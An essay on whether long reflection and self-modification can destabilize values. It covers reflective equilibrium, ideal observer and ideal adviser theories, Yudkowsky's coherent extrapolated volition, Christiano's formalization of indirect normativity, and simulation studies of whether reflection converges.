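# Can Deliberate Reflection and Self-Modification Destabilize an Agent's Values?

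## What is idealized reflection, and what must go right for it to work?

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which someone examines their own values with more knowledge, time and ability than they really have. Philosophers use it to define what is good for a person, or what is morally right, as whatever that person or some suitably improved judge would settle on at the end. Since the early 2000s, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have applied this idea to AI. Nobody can write down everything that humans care about, so these researchers suggest that a very powerful AI should work out for itself what people would want after reflecting well, and aim at that.

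Idealized reflection is attractive because people change their minds about what matters, and often have good reason to think the change was an improvement. A theory that treated their current wants as final would preserve their current mistakes. But the idea relies on a psychological assumption that a mind can examine and rework itself for a long time, perhaps a very long time, and still be a good judge at the end. Real people do sometimes reflect hard on their values and try to remake themselves, and some of them come out worse. Whether that should worry anyone who relies on idealized reflection depends on what exactly it requires.

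### Four things that can happen to values

A person's values are what they care about for its own sake and use to judge outcomes. Caring whether one's children grow up honest is a value, while a craving for coffee is only a passing want. Reflection means deliberately examining one's values and beliefs to decide whether to keep or revise them. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own motives or habits of thought or, for an AI, its instructions, code or weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system behaves). A man who asks himself whether his ambition is worth what he gives up for it is reflecting. If he then spends months training himself to stop caring about promotion, he is modifying himself.

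People tend to lump the results together as "value change", though at least four different things can happen.

An endorsed change is one that the agent approves of, and it matters which version of the agent approves. For example, a lawyer who suspects that she works too much might spend a year thinking it over and come to care more about her family than about making partner. This is about as strong as endorsement gets, because her earlier self wanted to find out and was ready to follow the answer, and her later self is glad she did.

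Value drift is gradual change that the agent did not choose and might not have approved beforehand. A doctor takes a well-paid city post for two years to clear his debts, planning to return to the village clinic he trained for. Fifteen years later he is still in the city and cares mostly about his standing among the other consultants. He may well say he is content, though his younger self would have been dismayed. His approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because he is judging it by the values that drifted. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, describes an extreme case in which a pill makes anyone who swallows it think it right to murder children. Someone who has taken the pill approves of the result, but that approval is no reason to take it.

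Divergence is the problem that a person could reach different values on reflection depending on the life they lead. Suppose an eighteen-year-old has a place at both a seminary and a military academy. At fifty they could be a priest or a colonel, sane and well informed either way, and each would think the other had missed the point of life. Nothing has gone wrong in either life, so there seem to be two answers to what the eighteen-year-old "would want on reflection".

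Breakdown is the loss of the ability to judge, to be motivated or to function. For example, a student might spend a winter asking whether any of his goals can be justified and find that every justification needs another. By spring, he cannot get himself to lectures or decide what to eat. His values may not have changed. He would still say that friendship matters, even though he has stopped answering his friends' calls.

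In real cases, endorsed change, divergence and loss of judgment can occur together. Someone having a breakdown, for example, can also pick up new values. The distinction matters because theories of idealized reflection can accommodate a great deal of endorsed change, and some can accommodate divergence, but none works if the reflector can no longer judge.

### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of moral reflection is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and many philosophers use it without naming it.

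Rawls's method starts from considered judgements, which are moral judgements made in conditions that favour getting them right. The person must be capable of reaching the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. They must be in a fit state to do so, and so not scared or upset. Finally, they must want to get it right and have nothing to gain or lose from the result. Rawls also lets them discard judgements they hold only hesitantly. The drawback is that someone with far-right commitments who is hesitantly drawn to equality would discard at the outset the judgements that might have changed his mind.

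Next the person looks for general principles that fit the judgements and explain them. Suppose she is drawn to the principle that one should always do whatever produces the most welfare, but also judges that a sheriff must not hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. She can revise the principle or give up the judgement. She continues case by case until her principles and judgements agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, she only makes the opinions she began with consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other sciences.

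In the wide version, any belief can be revised. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points", and he allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically. The philosopher Michael DePaul describes someone who comes to accept the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche and ends up with moral beliefs that have no continuity with their old ones.

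Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version. He also conceded that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, because the judgements she starts from, or the course of the reflection itself, may affect the principles she settles on. This is path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order in which experiences and arguments arrive. Rawls could set the matter aside because defenders of the method claim that it can justify moral beliefs, not that it reliably finds moral truth. A harder problem is that the method can preserve bad starting beliefs. Mutual adjustment exposes a belief that conflicts with a person's other beliefs, but not one that they all support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a person who begins with an unwavering commitment to killing at random may still have it in equilibrium.

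### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Other philosophers described an ideal judge instead of a procedure. As Ben-Moshe recounts in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to apply a moral term to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning roughly that it can picture all those facts vividly at once. A summary of the theory from the Swiss university EPFL adds that the observer is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge is restricted to non-moral facts because it would be circular to define "right" through a being who already knows what is right.

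Firth remarked that any plausible account of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe treats this as an objection, arguing that nobody can tell how a being so remote from human feeling would react, or why its reactions should bind anyone. Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined judge that people build from long experience of judging others and being judged. As they build it, they correct for onlookers who turn out to be ignorant or biased.

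Firth's ideal observer has no history, which matters for whether reflection can damage the one who reflects. Firth simply grants the observer its powers, so it could not have been harmed by acquiring them. Disagreement could still be a problem, because the definition refers to *any* ideal observer. If two of them reacted differently to the same act, there would be no fact about whether the act was right. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, draws the moderate conclusion that if ideal observers agree on only some issues, the theory falls between objectivism and outright relativism.

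In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure for testing desires. He took it from clinical practice and called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though it is not a form of treatment. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt wanted talk of rational desires to replace talk of what is good.

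In Brandt's procedure, the person reflects on available information without the influence of anybody's prestige, evaluative language, external rewards or punishments, or artificially induced states of feeling, even relaxation. Real psychotherapy uses many of these, but Brandt excluded them because each could introduce somebody's values under the guise of facts. By his standard, a change of heart doesn't count as rational if it was produced by admiration for a teacher or by a trance.

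Sennett's best objection concerns people whose desires information doesn't change. Confronting a person in severe psychosis with the facts changes none of her desires, so they all count as rational under Brandt's test. Brandt could answer that he meant only people who function normally. Sennett grants this but replies that the difference may be one of degree, since many ordinary people have some craving that no amount of information will change. An alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and family would count as rational in wanting to drink. Brandt anticipated this result and accepted it, at least for desires that people learn so firmly in childhood that nothing extinguishes them. This is strange to accept, because under his test a desire that withstands the facts counts the same as one that persists because the person has stopped responding to them.

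Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, also relied on full information, but had the informed person advise his actual self. He imagined an ordinary person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless skill in fitting means to ends. A+ is asked what he would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's actual position. Whatever would satisfy the interests that A+ identifies is good for A. Philosophers call this an ideal adviser theory. A+ speaks for A's interests rather than his own because idealization has changed his own. For example, A may badly need more information, which A+ has no use for.

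Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and longs for milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, however unappealing Lonnie finds them.

Railton discusses the difficulties mostly in his footnotes. Giving a person all that information may disturb the psychology one is trying to measure, and he observes that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one reports. He thinks the theory needs something like the corrections physicists make for the effect of an instrument on what it measures. People can often say how one new belief would alter someone's desires, and a long enough chain of such small changes might lead from A to A+. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the result, which he admits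 is a big "if". He also accepts that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and that some people could turn out to have objective interests in things the rest of us find repulsive.

Still, Railton's version is sturdier than Brandt's. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus's wants follow from those facts. We can also check the advice without relying on Lonnie-Plus, because Tad, another dehydrated traveller, drinks clear fluids and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. So even if the adviser were damaged, we would have other ways to answer questions about dehydration. It is much less clear what other ways we would have to answer questions such as whether to become a priest or a colonel.

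### From philosophy to AI: coherent extrapolated volition

These theories were about the meaning of "good" and "right", and nobody had to implement them until people began to ask what goals to give a superintelligent machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended ideal-preference theories as a starting point, partly because human values are hard to specify directly. The most influential proposal had appeared in 2004.

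In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal builders should give a superintelligence if they could give it any goal. He harshly criticized short lists of moral principles, arguing that the people who wrote them would get some principles wrong and that the machine would ignore everything they left out. He proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that.

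Yudkowsky builds the idea from a simple case. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, because Fred would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was, and he would be disappointed with box A. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him.

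In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a powerful AI should look like. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible Freds would probably write different AIs, and wonders whether today's Fred would even recognize them. In the box case, the two Freds want the same thing and differ only in knowing one fact, but here what Fred cares about may also have changed, so we can't simply assume that he would thank us later.

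The definition has eight clauses. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what we would wish:

- if we "knew more". This is the diamond again: supply the missing facts and see what people would choose.
- if we "thought faster". Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would see a simple way and prefer it. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking more intelligently as well.
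- if we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has decided to kill Steve, and tells himself that Steve must be stopped because he hurts people. In truth he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would deepen with the years. Take away some of the hatred and Fred would be horrified at his plan, so killing Steve is no part of his volition.
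- if we "had grown up farther together". People develop in company, so the AI should not model what each would become "alone in a padded cell". Yudkowsky hopes that the social forces that make people kinder will come through as well.
- where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". If humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait.
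- where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This is no simple majority vote. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent.
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means counting only those desires and traits that a person would want counted.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which lets the procedure rewrite itself, or replace itself with something else entirely.

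The clause about the people we wished we were describes hypothetical self-modification. Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely alter their own motives, they would view predictable regret after an alteration much as they view regret over choosing the wrong box.

He also offers three measures of problems in extrapolating a person's wishes. He calls the measures ad hoc and expects to replace them. Spread measures unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow and no way to narrow it down. Muddle measures self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the reasons. At medium distance, they would need long education and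 argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky says that CEV does not force people's wishes to cohere, and that one possible result is that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. The AI acts where strong, clear wishes agree. Elsewhere it holds back, and if the extrapolation as a whole becomes too chaotic, it is supposed to stop without guessing. He also sets a lower bar for prevention than for positive action. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, he says that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In the same text he has second thoughts about where such rules belong, because requiring broad agreement could make it too hard to replace a poor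 starting procedure with a better one. He also accepts that there may be several self-consistent endpoints, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. How much people would in fact agree on is a separate question, and CEV can be a sensible proposal even if they would agree on less than Yudkowsky hoped, though it would then do less.

### Christiano's simulated deliberator

CEV was a sketch, and Yudkowsky described its core step, turning a model of a mind into a volition, as "something complicated". In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to replace the sketch with a definition. The term "indirect normativity" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page explains it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

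The formal idea is short. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world w like this:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The AI should then choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w), given that it does a. Christiano defines "an idealized process of reflection" with a thought experiment. An emulation of a particular human being, which is a simulation detailed enough to think as that person does, has access to powerful resources in a hypothetical environment. It deliberates for as long as it needs, and the definition uses whatever values it eventually decides on. Nobody has to run this simulation, because the AI only has to estimate those values, much as one can estimate the result of a calculation too long to carry out.

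Christiano made the proposal partly because people trying to avert a catastrophe have little time for moral philosophy, so it makes sense to leave the philosophy to someone with more time, even if that person is hypothetical. He did not think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and he would not have wanted anyone to run an AI with these values. But to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and because it was precise, critics could say exactly what was wrong with it.

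Yudkowsky's proposal draws on billions of people and ignores most of what they disagree about, but this definition depends on a single person, thinking alone or with whatever company the set-up provides, perhaps for far longer than any human life. The definition accepts whatever that person concludes. If the person became obsessed or deranged along the way, the AI would faithfully pursue the values of someone obsessed or deranged, unless the set-up included some way of catching it.

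### The four conditions

Between them these proposals need four things to go right, though not every proposal needs all four.

One condition is that the reflector keeps functioning. Rawls builds this into his idea of a considered judgement, since a person whom reflection has left frightened no longer meets his requirements for making one. Brandt's account has trouble with the psychotic patient because it leaves this condition out. Yudkowsky jokes that one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes off the waving leaves. Checking for spread (unpredictability), muddle (inconsistency) and distance (how hard the result is for the present Fred to understand) would not reliably detect this kind of failure. A ruined mind can be predictable and consistent, and although the present Fred might not understand it,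 he would have the same difficulty with great wisdom.

Later judgements must also deserve more trust than earlier ones, or there is no reason to prefer the end of the process to its beginning. But the standard of improvement has to come from the unimproved person. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", without help from any higher wisdom. One may ask what a better-informed version of a person would count as wisdom, then ask the version who meets that standard the same question, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from the original person. Each step then inherits the faults of the one before. Arbital adds that some inputs change minds without being good reasons (certain moving patterns might in effect hack a human brain), so the person must also be able to endorse some way of telling valid arguments from those that merely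 persuade. Brandt tried to filter out such inputs by banning the influence of prestige and reward.

Reflection converges if different starting points or routes lead to the same values. Firth's theory requires a strong form of convergence, in which all ideal observers agree. Railton's requires only that the values one person ends up with not depend much on the order in which he learns things.

Finally, errors have to be corrected along the way, because nobody starts out right. The proposals look for correction in quite different places: conflicts between one's beliefs, facts, how well a life goes, and other people. CEV adds a search for future regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If correction happens entirely inside the reflecting mind, it gets worse as that mind does.

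| Proposal | Reflector keeps functioning | Later judgements deserve more trust | Process converges | Errors get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | Needed throughout | Needed | Not needed; one person may have several equilibria | Where beliefs clash with each other |
| Firth's ideal observer | True by stipulation | True by stipulation | Needed in full, or some moral questions have no single answer | The observer has no factual errors to correct |
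| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Needed, though the definition omits it | Needed, with social pressure shut out | Not between people | Only what facts and logic can shift |
| Railton's ideal adviser | Needed in A+ | Needed | Not between people; the order of learning should not matter | Partly, by how A fares |
| CEV | Needed in the people whose wishes carry the result | Needed, more for positive action than for vetoes | Only where the AI acts | By looking ahead for regret and rewriting the procedure |
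| Christiano's formalization | Needed for the whole deliberation | Needed in full | Not needed to get an answer, but without it the answer is partly luck | Only if the person or the set-up sees to it |

For CEV, the gap between convergence and functioning matters more than the table shows. When people's extrapolated wishes are spread out or conflict, the AI does less. But if very long reflection tended to wear people down in the same way, nearly everyone's extrapolated self might end up indifferent to most of what people now love. Those selves would agree with one another, so the test for coherence would not detect the damage. Yudkowsky has other defences that carry some weight. Hardly anyone wishes to become like that, so the clause about the people we wished we were ought to exclude it, and a wish at such a distance should carry little positive force. But both defences require the AI to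 recognize the change as damage. Yudkowsky explains the extrapolation as an idealized version of what would happen if someone put new knowledge into your mind, had you sit and think for a year, or watched you grow up for another fifty. The effects of a year of hard thinking can be studied, at least partly, but the 2004 proposal has no data on them.

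## Would careful reflection lead to one set of values or many?

Reflecting before you act can raise the expected value of your choice. Suppose you have to choose between two jobs. You are sure the first is worth 5 to you. You value the second at 4 because you haven't worked out how much you would care about what it offers, and it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 8 or 0. If you choose today, you take the first job and get 5. If you reflect first, half the time you find that the second job is worth 8 and take it, and half the time you find that it is worth 0 and take the first. On average you get (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5.

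Reflecting gains you 1.5, even though the second job's average value stays at 4, because you can choose differently depending on what you find. In general, if your present valuation of each option equals the average of the valuations you might reach, and reflecting uses no resources, then reflecting first cannot lower the value you expect to get.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind about an agent who looks more closely at the option it currently likes best. Say your favourite plan, worth 5, is to move to the country. Then you notice that you could live near your parents or near the sea, which you had lumped together. Before you drew the distinction, your valuation of the plan was an average over the two versions:

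U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

Here U₀(A) is the present value of the plan, u₁ and u₂ are the values you will assign to its two versions, q is the probability that you would carry it out in the first way, and E means the average over everything you might discover. London and Mohseni call this equation the refinement reflection principle. The better version is worth more than any mixture of the two, unless they are worth the same. So if there is some chance that they differ in value, you can expect to do strictly better by examining them before you act.

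They also give a rule for when to stop reflecting. If each round of thought loses you a fixed amount and gains you less than the last, you should continue only while the next round's expected gain is at least as large as that loss. In the example of the two jobs, reflection that lost you 2 would not be worth it. A deliberator in a thought experiment loses nothing by reflecting, so this rule gives it no reason to stop while there is anything left to gain.

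The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform what a person wants, and model only the "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". Their result covers a woman who works out what she means by a good life, but not one who comes to want a different life. The proposals for idealized reflection allow for both.

### When to trust a later self

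Suppose that reflecting convinces you that the second job is worth 8, whatever it is really worth. You would take the job every time and get 4 on average, which is worse than the 5 you would have had without reflecting. You could foresee this mistake, because you value the job at 4 today and know that you will value it at 8 tomorrow. The refinement reflection principle rules out this kind of predictable shift.

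A process can satisfy the principle and still be worthless. Imagine that reflection makes you value the second job at 8 or 0 at random, regardless of its true value. Your average report is 4, which matches what you think now, so you might calculate that reflecting is worth 6.5, as before. But when you report 8 and take the second job, you get only 4 on average, and when you report 0 and take the first job, you get 5, so your overall average is 4.5. London and Mohseni measure the gain by the agent's later valuations, so their theorem would assign this process the same benefit as an accurate one. To be safe, you need the stronger condition that when you report 8, the job is worth 8 on average.

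Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle with this stronger form, though for beliefs, in *Belief and the Will* (1984). His reflection principle is

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

On the supposition that you will later have confidence r in some claim H, you should have confidence r in it now. For example, on the supposition that tomorrow's forecast will leave you 70 per cent sure of rain on Sunday, you should already be 70 per cent sure of it.

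David Christensen replied in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) with the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it knows she will soon have this confidence, but she would be mad to treat that as evidence that she can fly. This suggests that you should defer to a later self only if you expect it to have learned something and reasoned well from it. The pill in the previous section that makes people approve of murder is the same kind of case, except that it changes a value instead of a belief.

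But the lesson is harder to apply to values. Bystanders can see that the woman on the drug isn't flying. If a year of studying philosophy leaves a man caring less about his friends, his friends will say that something has gone wrong with him, and he will say that he used to be sentimental. There may be no third party who can settle the disagreement.

### Small differences that grow

Reflection could also send people to different places without corrupting anyone. A toy model shows how. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight someone puts on loyalty to their own community, with the rest going to equal concern for everybody. Each round of reflection replaces w with

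w′ = 3w² − 2w³

One way to read the formula is that the person thinks about three cases. Their present leanings influence how they see each case, so each favours loyalty with probability w, and the new weight is the probability that at least two of the three favour loyalty.

Someone who starts at 0.45 moves to 0.43, then 0.39, 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.02, and after eight rounds has practically no loyalty left. Someone who starts at 0.55 moves by the same amounts in the opposite direction and ends with practically nothing but loyalty. Someone at exactly 0.5 stays there, but even the slightest change in either direction moves them further away. The two people began with nearly the same outlook, used the same procedure and made no mistakes by its standards.

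The timing of an argument can matter as much as its content. Suppose a moving speech about neighbourliness adds 0.1 to the weight on loyalty. If the person at 0.45 hears it at the outset, their weight rises to 0.55 and then to 1. If they hear it after two rounds, their weight rises from 0.39 to 0.49 and still falls to 0. The same speech can therefore lead the same person to opposite results depending on when they hear it, and more reflection makes this path dependence worse.

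Under a different rule, w′ = 0.5w + 0.3, each round halves the person's distance from 0.6, so everyone converges on 0.6 regardless of where they began or which speeches they heard. Nobody knows which of these rules, if either, resembles human moral thought. An online comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, raises the possibility that a person's judgements never settle, and keep moving from one outlook to another as the person revisits old arguments.

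### What simulated reflection does

Some philosophers have turned reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit, into computer programs. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, gave a simulated agent a set of initial commitments and let it look for a theory that systematizes them. The agent then alternates between adjusting the theory and adjusting the commitments. As Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, explains, it tries to maximize a score

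Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F

where A measures how well the theory accounts for the current commitments, S how much the theory implies for its length, and F how close the commitments remain to the original ones. The weights α add up to 1.

Freivogel illustrates the model with the trolley problem. An agent holds that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. One simple principle is that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the agent adopts the principle and gives up its view about diverting the trolley. Someone else could just as reasonably have kept that view and looked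 for another principle.

A run of this model always settles, according to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a web page from Betz's research group. Freivogel tested whether different runs settle on the same result, using 13,000 randomly generated problems of seven sentences each. He gave each problem two random sets of initial commitments, for 26,000 starts in total. About half of them, 13,621, reached at least one full equilibrium, meaning the best available score and a theory that implies all of the commitments and nothing else. The rest stopped short of that.

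| What Freivogel measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Starts with a full equilibrium that had only one | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| Pairs of starts, each with only one, that reached the same one | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |
| Pairs that were compatible before reflection | 7% |
| Pairs that were compatible after reflection | 31% |

Two positions are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 to 31 per cent after reflection, so reflection brought the agents closer together, though most pairs still contradicted each other. The rise probably overstates the convergence a little. The random starting positions often contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with every position, and some of the rise may come from agents resolving contradictions in their own views without moving towards anyone else's.

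Freivogel also ran 30 problems from every possible starting point. In a typical problem, 870 starting points led to only 22 endpoints, so reflection eliminated most positions. Yet in all 30 problems, for every sentence, some endpoint included it and another included its negation. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several positions, but not every position. That seems a fair conclusion from a model in which the sentences have no content and the agents never talk to each other. Real people start with much more in common than random agents, but they also have to think about far more than seven sentences, and he expects that to increase the number of endpoints.

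Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic. Their agents consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. There are 128 non-trivial principles, so two agents choosing at random would pick the same one less than 1 per cent of the time. When an agent's principle clashes with its intuition about a case, the agent can overrule the intuition, postpone the case, or change the principle's central case or tolerance.

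The model's rules guarantee that every agent reaches its own equilibrium. But agents left to themselves tended to diverge, and could do so even when they shared starting principles, intuitions and ways of handling conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model to make equilibrium easy, so they argue that real people would converge no better. I'm wary of that inference in one respect, because the simulated agents never reconsider a verdict.

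That gives the earliest cases more influence than they have on people who can change their minds, so it may exaggerate the effect of order.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agreement in real communities comes largely from members influencing one another. That makes the agreement less reassuring, because people who talk can wear each other down as well as correct each other's mistakes, and the resulting agreement looks much the same in both cases.

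### Is there one fully informed self?

Ideal adviser theories seem to avoid these problems because they skip the process of reflection and start with a version of you who already knows everything relevant. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that such a person could exist.

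To tell you which life would be best for you, the adviser has to know what each one is like to live. Sobel points out that knowing what some lives are like can prevent the adviser from knowing what others are like. Part of what it is like to live as an Amish farmer is never having lived in any very different way, and an adviser who remembers being a nightclub owner and an astronaut can't have that experience. The adviser could instead live the lives one after another, with amnesia in between, and regain all the memories at the end. But it is far from clear that a mind that suddenly remembered a thousand incompatible lives would judge them well, or even stay sane.

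Rosati objects that what a person can appreciate depends on their character. A timid man and a reckless one would experience the same night at sea differently, and an adviser who could fully appreciate both experiences would need to be neither timid nor reckless. If the same is true of every trait that affects how a life feels, the adviser may have little in common with the person who wanted advice. It is then hard to see why that person should care what the adviser thinks.

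A defender of the theory can require less of the adviser. Railton's adviser only has to say what he would want if he were about to take the place of the person he advises, and many decisions would require only a modest amount of extra knowledge. One could also consult several advisers, each of whom knows some of the person's possible lives well. This makes the theory more believable, but the advisers may disagree, and someone then has to decide how to weigh their advice.

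The same difficulty arises in choosing how to idealize a person. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill write that any procedure has to settle how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far people may move from their starting point. They also suspect that many people would see their idealized self as an alien creature and ignore its advice. They refer to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written about this problem.

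If there are no facts about value apart from what people would want on reflection, we can't use such facts to decide which reflection procedure is right. You might choose one using your current preferences, but they may conflict, and they may be among the things you hoped to improve. Using your idealized preferences would be circular, because you would already have to know how to idealize them. People's approval of a procedure after going through it doesn't help much either, since people who had been successfully brainwashed would also approve. We can still hope that most sensible procedures lead to roughly the same values. Even if they don't, the results might overlap enough to be useful, for instance by including the view that nobody should spend their life torturing cats.

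### Settling too early

Armstrong, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, worries about how to tell when a process of reflection has finished. In reflective equilibrium, you stop when your morality is consistent and you no longer feel any urge to change it. You therefore judge your morality by its own standards, and the definition of the endpoint doesn't mention the values you started with. You hope those values will have led you to a good morality, but you could also end up with a callous one that is consistent and that you feel no urge to change.

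Mistakes make this worse because they tend to end the process early. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, but dropping either one removes the difficulty. Nothing in the person's outlook then gives them a reason to restore the lost value, so it is unlikely to return. The toy model behaves the same way, since a weight of 0 stays at 0.

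Even rare mistakes add up over a long deliberation. If each round carried a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing a particular value, that value would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rounds and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a careful deliberator might do far better. But a process that runs longer than any human life needs either a very low error rate or some way of recovering lost values.

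Armstrong's suggested remedies include preventing errors, staying close to the starting point, and working out what bad endpoints have in common so as to avoid them. One reader proposed that reflection should never be allowed to make a morality less complex, and Armstrong recalled having suggested something similar. Another reader objected that someone with one moral code for their own race and another for everyone else would improve by merging the two, even though this would make their morality simpler. That objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because a morality can sometimes become simpler without losing anything of value. A loss of complexity is still a reason to check what has gone missing.

 

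The same concern applies to the simulations. Freivogel thinks agreement rises in them because the model rewards simple theories. When he gave simplicity and scope more weight, more of the endpoints were compatible. Some of that agreement may therefore come from agents discarding views that were hard to fit into a simple theory.

### How much error can reflection correct?

In the toy model, everyone who starts above 0.5 ends at 1. Mathematicians call this range of starting points a basin of attraction, by analogy with the land that drains into one lake. If human values sit in a broad basin, people who start with somewhat mistaken values will still reach the right ones, and small errors along the way will do no lasting harm.

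Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asks whether we have any reason to believe this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* He was responding to Christiano's argument that a corrigible AI needs only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, because it will know that the overseer would want that idea to improve. A corrigible AI is one that helps its overseers correct it. Wei Dai replies that the overseer's own values may be distorted. A corrigible AI would faithfully help an overseer who has absorbed the errors of a contemporary ideology, and the two would reach good values only if the overseer's errors also tend to correct themselves.

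He is particularly concerned about preferences that affect how people's values change. Many people avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, admire moral certainty, and choose advisers who agree with them. Someone with a wrong opinion may well lose it if they enjoy criticism, but will probably keep it if they punish critics.

One commenter replies that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. General habits of good thinking are easier to get right than particular moral questions, and someone with good enough habits could remove mistakes faster than they introduce new ones. Wei Dai doubts that humanity will be so careful. He estimates that three people work full-time on how AI bears on these questions, and calls even that a generous overestimate. Another commenter describes how people could approve of each change as they make it and still end up in a state we would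 find appalling, such as doing nothing but stimulating their own pleasure centres. As an outside test, the commenter suggests that a change has damaged people if they could no longer survive as hunter-gatherers. The test is crude and would condemn some harmless changes, but it doesn't depend on whether the changed people are happy with the result.

### Would moral truth bring people together?

Moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, offers the most hopeful answer. Chemists who started with different theories ended up with the same periodic table because there were facts to discover. If there are moral facts and people can detect them, careful thinkers might converge for the same reason, and the order in which they heard the arguments would matter less and less.

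Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but they point out that people also have to act on what they discover, and the truth might be strange and demanding. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, some will avoid learning things that would oblige them to give up what they enjoy. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people may accept the truth and carry on as before, much as many now accept that they should give more to charity but don't.

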